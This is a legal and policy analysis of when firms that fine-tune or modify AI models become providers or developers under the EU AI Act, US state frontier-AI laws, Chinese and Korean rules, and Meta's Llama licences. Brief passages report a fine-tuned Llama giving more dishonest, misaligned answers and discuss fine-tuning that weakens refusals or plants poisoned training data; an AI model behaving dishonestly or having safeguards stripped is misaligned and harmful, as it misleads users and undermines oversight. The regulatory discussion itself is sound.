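Any behavioural test would also have to specify how the evaluator runs the model. The researchers who fine-tuned Llama later steered its activations towards honesty while it answered, without changing its weights. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, and the honesty score rose above the original model's. Pacchiardi and colleagues class steering as leaving the underlying model unmodified, so behaviour can change a great deal without producing a new model to classify.

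### What respondents wanted instead

Respondents to the AI Office's consultation disagreed about compute, though few rejected it outright. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and investors, rejected compute as the best measure of a model's generality but accepted it as the best measure of how much a model has been modified. AFME also wanted to require that the modification significantly expand the range of tasks or the types of input and output that the model can handle. This condition would spare banks that adapt models for narrow financial work. It would also exclude a fine-tune that made a model much less honest without teaching it anything new.

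BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, argued that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may identify the wrong firms as providers. It asked for a more flexible approach based on risk. A flexible test might classify individual cases more accurately, but firms would find it harder to know their status before an authority had examined the model.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, offers the most detailed alternative to measuring compute. It calls capability evaluations the best metric and proposes allowing them in place of compute. Under this proposal, a modification would not count as a significant change to a model's systemic risk if the new version scored no higher than the original in most relevant categories of advanced benchmarks, such as scientific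 reasoning, software engineering and autonomous tool use.

The submission concedes that benchmarks alone do not yet offer legal certainty, because models quickly reach the top scores, new tests replace old ones, and evaluators lack standard methods. The proposal also counts only improvement as change. The change in the fine-tuned Llama model could easily go undetected, since a model can become less honest without gaining a higher capability score. A draft of the EU's code of practice for these models addressed this by also requiring that the modification not be expected to alter risky tendencies or weaken safeguards.

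An optional test would also let a modifier calculate its compute, run the benchmarks and rely on whichever result kept it from becoming a provider. If the test required parity only in most categories, a model could pass despite improving sharply in one, perhaps the one that mattered most for its risks.

Developers can also get around compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold. These include fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and using more compute when the model answers questions.

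The AI Office's draft would have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if its training took the model's cumulative compute past 10^25 FLOP, however little it added. The industry submission objected that this could burden a small firm for a trivial change and discourage minor safety fixes. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, supported the rule because it would stop firms from avoiding the duties by splitting development between them. The one-third criterion in the final guidelines does not include this rule.

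The usual objection to behavioural tests is that they cost too much. Hacker and Holweg warn that a duty to test every fine-tune comprehensively would overwhelm many downstream firms. But *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit of training recipes like its own takes minutes to hours of compute, and concludes that access to the model is the greater obstacle. Those audits cover specific failures, and testing everything a general-purpose model can do would cost more. Test results for one trained version also don't show how the next will behave, so a firm that retrained its model every month would have to keep testing.

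Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major risks. Adding general industrial data would usually pass the review, whereas training on hate speech would not. The review costs much less than full testing and would catch many of the dangerous fine-tunes that fall below the threshold. However, it depends on the modifier recognising the danger from the data and the intended use. A reviewer could easily see that risky financial data might produce bad financial advice, but might not expect the model to become less honest about everything else.

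## Duties that pass to the modifier and duties that stay with the original provider

A modifier that becomes a provider is the provider only of the modified model, and the original provider keeps its duties for the model it released. The modifier's duties depend mainly on whether the base model carries systemic risk.

### Documentation, copyright and training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give separate documentation to firms that build the model into AI systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

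Recital 109 limits these duties to the modification itself, so a modifier can comply, for example, by adding information about its changes and new training data to the existing technical documentation. The European Commission applies the same limit to all four Article 53 duties, so the copyright policy and the summary have to cover only the data used for the modification. It sets no such limit on the duty to appoint a representative. Recital 109 also excludes people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research, and under it small firms should have simpler ways to comply.

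In Case B, which adds 6 trillion training tokens to the base model's 15 trillion, the modifier's summary would cover only 29% of the tokens used to train the finished model. For the rest, readers need the original provider's summary, which may not exist until August 2027 if the base model was on the market before August 2025. The Commission also lets providers of these older models omit information about the training data that is missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, provided that they disclose and justify the gaps.

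The modifier may also have no documentation to add to. The original provider gives its technical documentation to the authorities on request, not to modifiers. A second set of documentation would be more useful to modifiers because, according to the law firm Freshfields, it must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and describe how the provider developed the model. Under Article 53, the provider owes this set to firms that intend to integrate the model into an AI system, and a modifier that only publishes new weights does not clearly qualify.

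### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

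To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must not charge for any of this. A provider still qualifies if it sells optional support, but not if it offers the model only on a website that charges for access or carries paid advertising.

A limit on the number of users disqualifies a licence from the exemption because it restricts use. The Commission allows licences to require credit to the developer and redistribution on the same or comparable terms, and to include proportionate safety restrictions. A clause requiring a separate licence above a certain number of monthly users, like the one in Meta's Llama licence, serves none of these purposes. Charging for use above a certain scale also counts as monetisation. The provider loses the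 exemption even if none of its current users comes near the limit, because the test concerns the rights the licence grants.

A modifier's own release has to meet these conditions. If the modifier in Case B publishes its weights under a qualifying licence, it owes only the copyright policy and summary for its 6 trillion tokens. If it keeps the weights private and sells access, it also owes the technical documentation, even if the base model was open-source. The provider of an open-source base model may have no technical documentation because it was exempt, in which case the authorities would receive an account of the modification but not of the earlier training.

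The modifier cannot always choose the licence for its version. If the base model's licence has a user limit that also applies to later versions, the modifier cannot remove it and so cannot use the exemption.

### When the base model carries systemic risk

Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission.

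If a firm modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the new version, the European Commission presumes that this version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the one-third threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the modifier gives the amount of compute that triggered the duty, to two significant figures, and explains how it estimated that amount.

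The Commission does not limit these duties to the modification, because it considers the change in risk unforeseeable for the original provider. Limiting them would also be impractical, because a firm can describe its new training data separately from the old but cannot test the modification separately from the model. Suppose the base model contains a lot of information about dangerous pathogens but refuses to provide it, and the new training weakens its refusals. The danger comes from the information and the weaker refusals together, so the modifier has to test the whole model.

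CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, however, treats the modifier's duties as limited to the modification even when the change raises systemic-risk concerns. This reading fits the wording of Recital 109, which makes no exception for systemic risk, but it is hard to see how a modifier could assess the risk of only part of a model.

The modifier can argue in its notification that the new version does not present systemic risk. The modifier bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the model from the systemic-risk class. A better argument may be that the model has fallen behind the most advanced models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of these models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. Hacker and Holweg reject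 this moving standard, arguing that a model doesn't become safer when a better one comes out, and that its developer may then maintain it less carefully.

### Assessing risk without the original provider's records

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to carry out these duties. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk.

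Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the provider identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the overall risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The provider must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market and keep monitoring it afterwards.

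A modifier with the weights can do much of this alone. It can run the same tests on the base model and its own version, study public incident reports and model how somebody might misuse the new capabilities. It has less information about problems that began in the original training. For example, the code suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning, where somebody plants examples to corrupt the model. The modifier in Case B could check its own 6 trillion tokens but not the original 15 trillion.

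The original provider's test results would save the modifier a lot of work and show it where to look for problems. The code's preamble recognises the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers and mentions agreements to share information, but it does not entitle a modifier to those results. Without them, a well-funded modifier of an open-weight model could probably still produce a credible assessment, though a less complete one than the original provider's.

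The code also offers two ways to avoid repeating work. First, a provider can reuse the parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. Second, a provider can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. This comparison covers benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that shows this does not need independent external evaluators. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the provider need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. In both cases, the provider must still assess the risks.

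These provisions favour the original provider. According to the encyclopaedia article, the code states that the information needed for the comparison is typically available only for models from the same provider. A modifier also has a harder case to make, because it became a provider on the expectation that its changes had significantly altered the systemic risk. It could still succeed if, for instance, the new training had made the model less capable of causing serious harm.

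### What the original provider still owes

Even after somebody else makes a large modification to its model, the original provider must still keep the documentation for the original model up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout that model's lifecycle. If the original model carries systemic risk, the provider must also continue to assess and reduce that risk.

It is less clear who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though another company made the changes. This would be unworkable if the provider had to document every fine-tune, since the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know that a particular fine-tune exists. A narrower reading fits the Commission's argument about foreseeability better: the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to consider the kinds of small modification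 it can foresee, such as attempts to remove safeguards, but would not be responsible for each one.

If only original providers had duties, some models would have no responsible provider. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a firm that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Neither that firm nor the original provider would have to evaluate the fine-tuned model.

Orrick suggests that the original provider is no longer responsible if a licensee sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by applying the Act's rule on rebranded high-risk systems to models. On their reading, a company called Prompt that used an existing model under the name "PromptCompany-GPT" would become its provider, but could avoid this by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". If this is correct, a company's choice of name could matter more than the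 training it carried out. Their reading is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that a modifier becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly.

The original provider can also clearly exclude its model from distribution and use in the EU. If another firm nevertheless builds the model into a system for the EU market, the European Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The firm may not have modified the model at all, so the limit in recital 109 might not help it. It could have to document training that it did not carry out and has no records of.

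### Modified AI systems

Separate rules apply to AI systems, which combine a model with other components, such as a user interface. Under Article 25, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, without doing any training.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes two ways this can happen. The first is to make a substantial modification to a system that is already high-risk. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before going on the market. It must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

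In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses it to assess employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes would probably be a substantial modification. Retraining the system each year on recent applications is a harder case, because it may slightly change how well the system works for different groups.

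The second way is to give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes none of the model's weights.

General-purpose models have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so this test would not work for them as it stands. When a firm modifies a high-risk system and becomes its new provider, Article 25 requires the original provider to give it the information, technical access and help it needs. The Commission's guidelines mention no such duty towards firms that modify models. Hacker and Holweg would apply Article 25 by analogy to substantially modified models, which could fill this gap if a court agreed.

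The original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to assist under a written agreement, and it allows no such opt-out. CERRE considers it unclear which rule prevails when the system is also a component. CERRE also finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about a change, so the original provider may not know its help is needed.

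For firms that make many small changes, CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether the changes together amount to a substantial modification. A similar check for models would address the chains of 30% modifications that each fall below the one-third criterion. The high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

### Who pays when a modified model causes harm

A modifier may also have to pay compensation under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law.

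According to *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg explain that the directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. Defamation and discrimination fall under national law instead.

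Whether a modification is substantial depends on the applicable product safety rules. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act's definition, so that every new provider of a modified model is also a new manufacturer. This would spare firms from applying two tests. But the Act's definition refers to a conformity assessment, which general-purpose models lack. The Commission also says that its guidelines, including the one-third criterion, do not apply to liability.

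A court could instead turn to the EU's general product safety rules. Under these rules, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, creates a different hazard or increases the risk, and was not made by the consumer. A small fine-tune that made a model dangerous could meet this test while using a tiny fraction of the compute set by the threshold. Hacker and Holweg accept that a firm could be a manufacturer without being a provider under the AI Act.

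The modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This rule works well for a car with new brakes, but it is much harder to apply to a model after full fine-tuning, which leaves no part clearly untouched. Even with a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, the model's answers depend on the adapter and those weights together.

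Hacker and Holweg propose joint testing to work out who caused the harm. The original provider tests the base model, and the modifier repeats the same tests on its version. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is responsible. If the base model also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is responsible. Both may be liable if the modification made an existing problem worse.

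The tests need an unaltered copy of the base model, so Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary repository where providers could deposit one. If a provider did not deposit a copy, the law would presume that the fault lay in its model. The provider could rebut the presumption with documentation or by confidentially showing evidence to a neutral third party. The presumption would require new legislation.

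Joint testing should work well for frequent errors, such as a chatbot that regularly treats one group of insurance customers worse. Rare failures are harder to trace. If a modified model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, and the base model fails at the same rate, a tester needs about 30,000 replies from the base model to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The comparison can also be misleading when a modifier removes safeguards, because the base model passes the test by refusing to answer, even though its original training supplied the dangerous knowledge. The original provider might still be liable if it failed to protect the model against foreseeable alterations.

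### The duties in Case B

The modifier in Case B meets the one-third criterion, but its model stays below the compute threshold for systemic risk. The second version of the case is the same, except that the Commission has designated the base model as a systemic-risk model.

| Duty | Ordinary base model | Base model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of documentation | For the modification, unless the new model is open-source | Probably for the modification, with no open-source exemption |
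| Copyright policy and training summary | For the 6 trillion new tokens | Probably for the 6 trillion new tokens |
| EU representative, if the modifier is outside the EU | Yes, unless the new model is open-source | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | For the whole modified model |

In the second version, once the modifier commits to training on 6 trillion tokens, it knows it will pass the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts. If it follows the code, it must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release.

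Keeping the model in-house could also reduce the modifier's duties. CERRE notes that the Act's duties for models do not, in principle, apply to a firm's own model if the firm uses it only for internal processes. Those processes must not be essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The modifier of the ordinary base model might therefore have no duties under Articles 53 and 54. The modifier of the systemic-risk base model would still have all the duties in the right-hand column, because the exception does not cover systemic-risk models.

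## Definitions in American, Chinese and other public law

The EU's one-third criterion measures a modification against the original model. American state laws use fixed compute thresholds and cover only the very largest models. China's rules apply mainly to services that firms offer to the public.

### Treating derivatives as part of the original model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made developers responsible for what other people build from their models. It passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, he was concerned about which models it covered.

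The bill applied to "covered models", which were trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever fine-tuned it became a developer with all the duties that entailed. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds.

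The lower figure is 30% of the minimum for a covered model, close to the EU's one-third. But the figure was fixed, so it was a smaller share of the compute used to train larger models. For a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a modification using 6% of that number would have been enough.

Below that threshold, the bill used the term "covered model derivative" for unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered after training by means other than fine-tuning. The term also covered copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the bill's main test implies, then $10 million buys 10^25 operations. A copy fine-tuned with less than that would have been neither a derivative nor a covered model, even though an unmodified copy was a derivative.

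This looks like a drafting mistake, but it might not have mattered much. Before training a covered model, the developer needed a written safety protocol explaining how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning at any cost.

The original developer also had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The protocol had to address the possible use of the model to create another covered model. The original developer therefore had to anticipate large modifications, even though anyone who made one would also have become a developer. The developer could not release the model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

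Some duties, including protecting the weights, being able to shut the model down and reporting safety incidents, extended only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". This limit was sensible because a developer cannot shut down a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Before release, an open-weight developer would still have had to assess what other people might do with its weights.

The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that the actions of a model and its derivatives could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them". The requirement applied only as far as reasonably possible, but it would have given open-weight developers a legal reason to invest in watermarks or fingerprints.

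### Adding later training to the original compute

California's next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), dropped the term "derivative". It regulates "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

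Under SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. The rule is less clear when one firm trains the original model and another fine-tunes it.

The definition of a frontier developer is ambiguous when someone modifies another firm's model. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. On one reading, the modifier must use more than 10^26 operations itself. On the other, the original training run counts toward the threshold, so the modifier can qualify even if the other firm supplied most of the compute.

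The words "the person has used" favour the first reading. Another reason to prefer it is that, if the original compute counted, a student who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model on a rented chip could become a frontier developer. The second reading makes more sense when the base model is just below the threshold and the modification pushes it above. Under the first reading, the finished model could then exceed 10^26 operations without having a frontier developer.

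Published summaries don't settle whose compute counts in deciding whether a person is the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the compute threshold as cumulative, covering both initial training and later modifications, but that explains only which models the law covers.

New York adopted California's definitions when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The amended version drops the cost test.

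*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains both the rule for adding later training and the words "the person has used, or intends to use". Someone who modifies a model in New York therefore faces the same uncertainty as someone who does so in California. The law firm Davis Polk also reads the two states' thresholds as identical.

### The rule that Illinois removed

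Illinois briefly considered an express rule for modifiers. On 19 May 2026, a state senator filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which covered "a modified or derivative version" made by an unaffiliated person. The original trainer would not then have counted as the frontier developer, but the modifier would have if it met the definition with respect to its own version.

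Two days later, the same senator filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that deleted both sentences without giving a reason. The Senate passed the bill that day after adopting four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

Read literally, the first sentence of the deleted rule could have ended the original trainer's status as a frontier developer as soon as any outsider fine-tuned the model. The second sentence would not have settled whether the modifier's total included the original training. Legislators may have removed both sentences simply to match California and New York, so the removal doesn't show that they wanted the original developer to answer for every derivative.

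The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions as closely tracking those of the other two states, but the Illinois definition of a frontier developer omits their phrase "the person has used", which matters to modifiers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model.

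That makes it easier to argue in Illinois that a modifier's total computing power includes the original training, because the specifications include it. The argument is still open to doubt, because a person who trains a model "using computing power" would ordinarily be the one using that power. It would also be strange if the same fine-tune made someone a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California.

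### Cases A and B under the state laws

None of these laws would apply to Case A or Case B as described. Even Case B totals only 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the American threshold. The modifier in Case B is a provider in the EU but has no duties under the three state laws.

The rules produce different results only for larger models. The table multiplies the compute of the base model and both modifications by 12 and then by 20. The modification in Case B remains 40% of the base model's compute, so it always exceeds the EU's one-third criterion.

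| Base model's training compute | Case | Modifier a developer under SB 1047? | Modifier a frontier developer now, if only its own compute counts? | If the original training also counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | A and B | No | No | No |
| 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP (12 times) | A | No | No | No |
| 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP (12 times) | B | Probably not | No | Yes |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP (20 times) | A | No | No | Yes |
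| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP (20 times) | B | Yes | No | Yes |

Case B is 12 times the size and adds 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to just under 1.06 × 10^26. SB 1047 would probably not have covered it, because the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to modifications of a model that was already covered, and the bill had no provision for adding the two amounts.

At 20 times the size, the fine-tuning in Case A takes 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $8,400 at the price implied by SB 1047. Treating that modifier as a frontier developer seems excessive. But if only a modifier's own compute counts, the modifier in Case B is not a frontier developer either, despite adding 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost around $50 million. A separate threshold for modifications, like the one in SB 1047, would distinguish between the two cases.

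### What a modifier would owe in the three states

A modifier that counted as a frontier developer would have fewer duties than a provider of a systemic-risk model has in the EU. California, New York and Illinois all require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states.

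If a frontier developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report. In Illinois, the framework requirement and annual independent audits start in 2028.

The laws do not define "substantially modified", but they require each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. The developer can therefore choose its own test, including a behavioural one, but has a reason to choose one that few changes would meet. The Illinois audits may help, because the auditor must check compliance with the reporting rules as well as the framework.

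This part of the state laws requires the original developer to report its own substantial modifications, but leaves unclear the position of an outsider who modifies the model. This is almost the reverse of the European Commission's lifecycle rule, under which only an outsider's changes can make someone a new provider.

The original developer may also have to consider what outsiders will do with its model. The three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to serious harm. Deployment includes making the model available for others to modify. An open-weight developer that could foresee people removing the safeguards would therefore find it hard to leave that possibility out of its assessment, even though the laws never mention derivatives.

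The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* does not prevent a large frontier developer from asserting that another person may be responsible, for example when a modified version of its model causes harm. The law's civil penalties for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers, and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A small modifier could therefore have reporting duties in New York without facing those penalties.

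### The abandoned export rule

The US Commerce Department used the same figure of 10^26 operations in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to send the weights of the largest closed models to many countries. It exempted weights the developer had already published. In May 2025, the department announced it would rescind the rule.

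Under the export rule, whether a model's weights were published mattered more than who had made the model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model produces new weights, so if the modifier kept them private, the exemption for published weights did not by itself cover them. The rule would not have covered Cases A and B anyway, because their total compute is too low.

### Attaching duties to the service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to firms that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

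The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has a separate registration procedure for applications that directly call a model that has already been filed. Local offices handle these registrations. The application must show users the name and filing number of the model it uses.

A firm that puts its own chat interface on a filed model would normally register. The modifiers in Cases A and B change the weights, so if they run the resulting models themselves, they are no longer just calling the original. They would probably have to file, whether they had trained on 1 billion tokens or 6 trillion. If they published the weights without offering a service, the measures might not apply to them.

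South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has no separate category for modified models. It distinguishes firms that develop and provide AI from firms that use other companies' AI in their own products or services. A firm that retrains an existing model and sells access to it could fit both descriptions, and the Act sets no threshold for how much retraining turns a user into a developer. Its additional safety duties depend on the cumulative compute used for training. The word "cumulative" suggests that the base model's compute counts towards the total, but it is unclear whether a firm that modifies a model takes on these duties when another firm did most of the training.

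## Derivative clauses in the Llama licence and other open-weight licences

A light fine-tune such as Case A triggers no duties under the EU's one-third criterion or the American state laws, but it can still leave the modifier with obligations to the base model's developer. Developers publish open-weight models under licences, and most of these licences cover altered versions, however small the alteration. A licence's derivative clause defines which later models the licence covers and what their makers must do.

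### The Llama 4 licence clause by clause

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight language models, and each version has its own licence. The latest is the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a contract governed by Californian law. A firm accepts it by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the "Llama Materials". These are the weights, code and documentation that Meta distributes, and "any portion thereof".

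Licensees may use, copy, distribute and modify the Llama Materials and create derivative works from them, free of charge. The main duties begin when a licensee distributes or makes available the materials, a derivative work, or a product or service that contains either. The licensee must supply a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the user interface or in the documentation. Copies of the Llama Materials must also include a text file with a copyright notice. A firm that fine-tunes Llama and uses the result only internally probably has none of these duties.

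Under the Llama licence, anyone who uses the Llama Materials or their outputs to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an AI model, and then releases that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Meta sets no minimum amount of Llama material or output that triggers this rule. Read literally, it would apply even if a Llama model had written only 1 million of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the new model.

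All use must comply with Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids uses such as fraud, weapons development and running critical infrastructure. The policy also prohibits any attempt to remove safety measures, so fine-tuning Llama 4 to stop it refusing dangerous requests breaches the licence. Licensees agree not to "allow others to use" the model for banned purposes, though a developer that publishes modified weights has little control over how others use them.

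Under the policy, Meta also withholds the licence's rights in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies with their principal place of business in the European Union and individuals domiciled there. Llama 4's released models are multimodal, so a German firm could not be the modifier in Case A if the base model were Llama 4. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a non-EU firm may still sell products containing these models in the EU, and may have developers in its EU offices work on them.

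Companies with more than 700 million monthly active users need a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The count includes affiliates' products but covers only the calendar month before the version's release. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, that month is March 2025. Growing or shrinking afterwards does not change whether a company needs Meta's permission, so a start-up that passes 700 million users in 2027 does not need it. In effect, the clause excludes a short list of companies that were already very large when the model came out. It does not apply to someone who receives Llama as part of a finished product for end users.

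People who modify Llama own their modifications and derivative works, subject to Meta's ownership of the Llama Materials. This is odd for a fully fine-tuned model, because each weight combines Meta's original value with the modifier's adjustment, so anyone who distributes the model distributes both.

Meta may terminate the agreement for any breach, and the licensee must then delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. The licence also ends if the licensee sues, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property. The termination clause does not mention derivative works, so a firm could argue that it may keep a fine-tuned model in which every weight has changed. Meta could reply that the model still contains a portion of the Llama Materials. A firm could perhaps keep a separate LoRA adapter, but could not run it without the base weights, which the firm would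 have had to delete.

### What counts as a derivative work

The Llama licence repeatedly uses the phrase "derivative works" but never defines it. The phrase comes from copyright law, which in the United States defines a derivative work as one based on one or more earlier works, such as a translation or a film of a novel. This definition is hard to apply to model weights, especially if copyright does not protect them.

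Meta's drafting also leaves some doubt about whether a fine-tune is a derivative work. The clauses on permitted uses and ownership list "derivative works" and "modifications" separately, which suggests that they differ. The clause that requires a copy of the agreement and the "Built with Llama" display mentions derivative works but not modifications. A modifier could therefore argue that its fine-tune is only a modification and that neither duty applies. The argument is weak, because the same clause covers any AI model that contains the Llama Materials, but defining the two terms would have prevented it.

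In its FAQ, Meta treats a product or service that "is built on or incorporates" Llama as a derivative work, and one of its examples is an AI tool whose developer may not have changed any weights. On this reading, the amount of further training is irrelevant. A model trained on text that Llama generated "may not be based on or incorporate Llama", so its developer has to follow the naming rule but need not display "Built with Llama".

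The FAQ is not part of the contract, and it does not always match the licences. According to the FAQ, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibit using outputs to train any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". The licences themselves prohibit using outputs to improve any other large language model, which would leave a developer free to train an image classifier on those outputs.

The missing definition of "derivative work" makes little difference for an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 4, because the naming rule applies whether or not the model is a derivative work. It matters more for adapters published alone and for merges, and it mattered more under the older licences.

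### From Llama 2 to Muse

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) had the same 700-million-user limit and ownership clause, but no display duty or naming rule. Meta (2024) added both with Llama 3. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) no longer bans using outputs to improve other models, and its naming rule also covers models improved this way. According to the FAQ, this change came with Llama 3.1.

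| Licence | Display duty | Name of later models | Using outputs to improve other language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | None | No rule | Banned, except to improve Llama 2 and its derivative works |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | Starts with "Llama 3" | Banned, except to improve Llama 3 and its derivative works |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) | "Built with Llama" | Starts with "Llama" | Allowed, but the naming rule applies |

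The Llama 3 licence's requirement to display attribution covered any product or service that "uses" the model, whereas the later licences cover one that "contains" it. A website that sends questions to a Llama model on another company's servers uses Llama but does not obviously contain it. Meta's FAQ has the phrase "built on or incorporates", which is closer to the Llama 3 wording.

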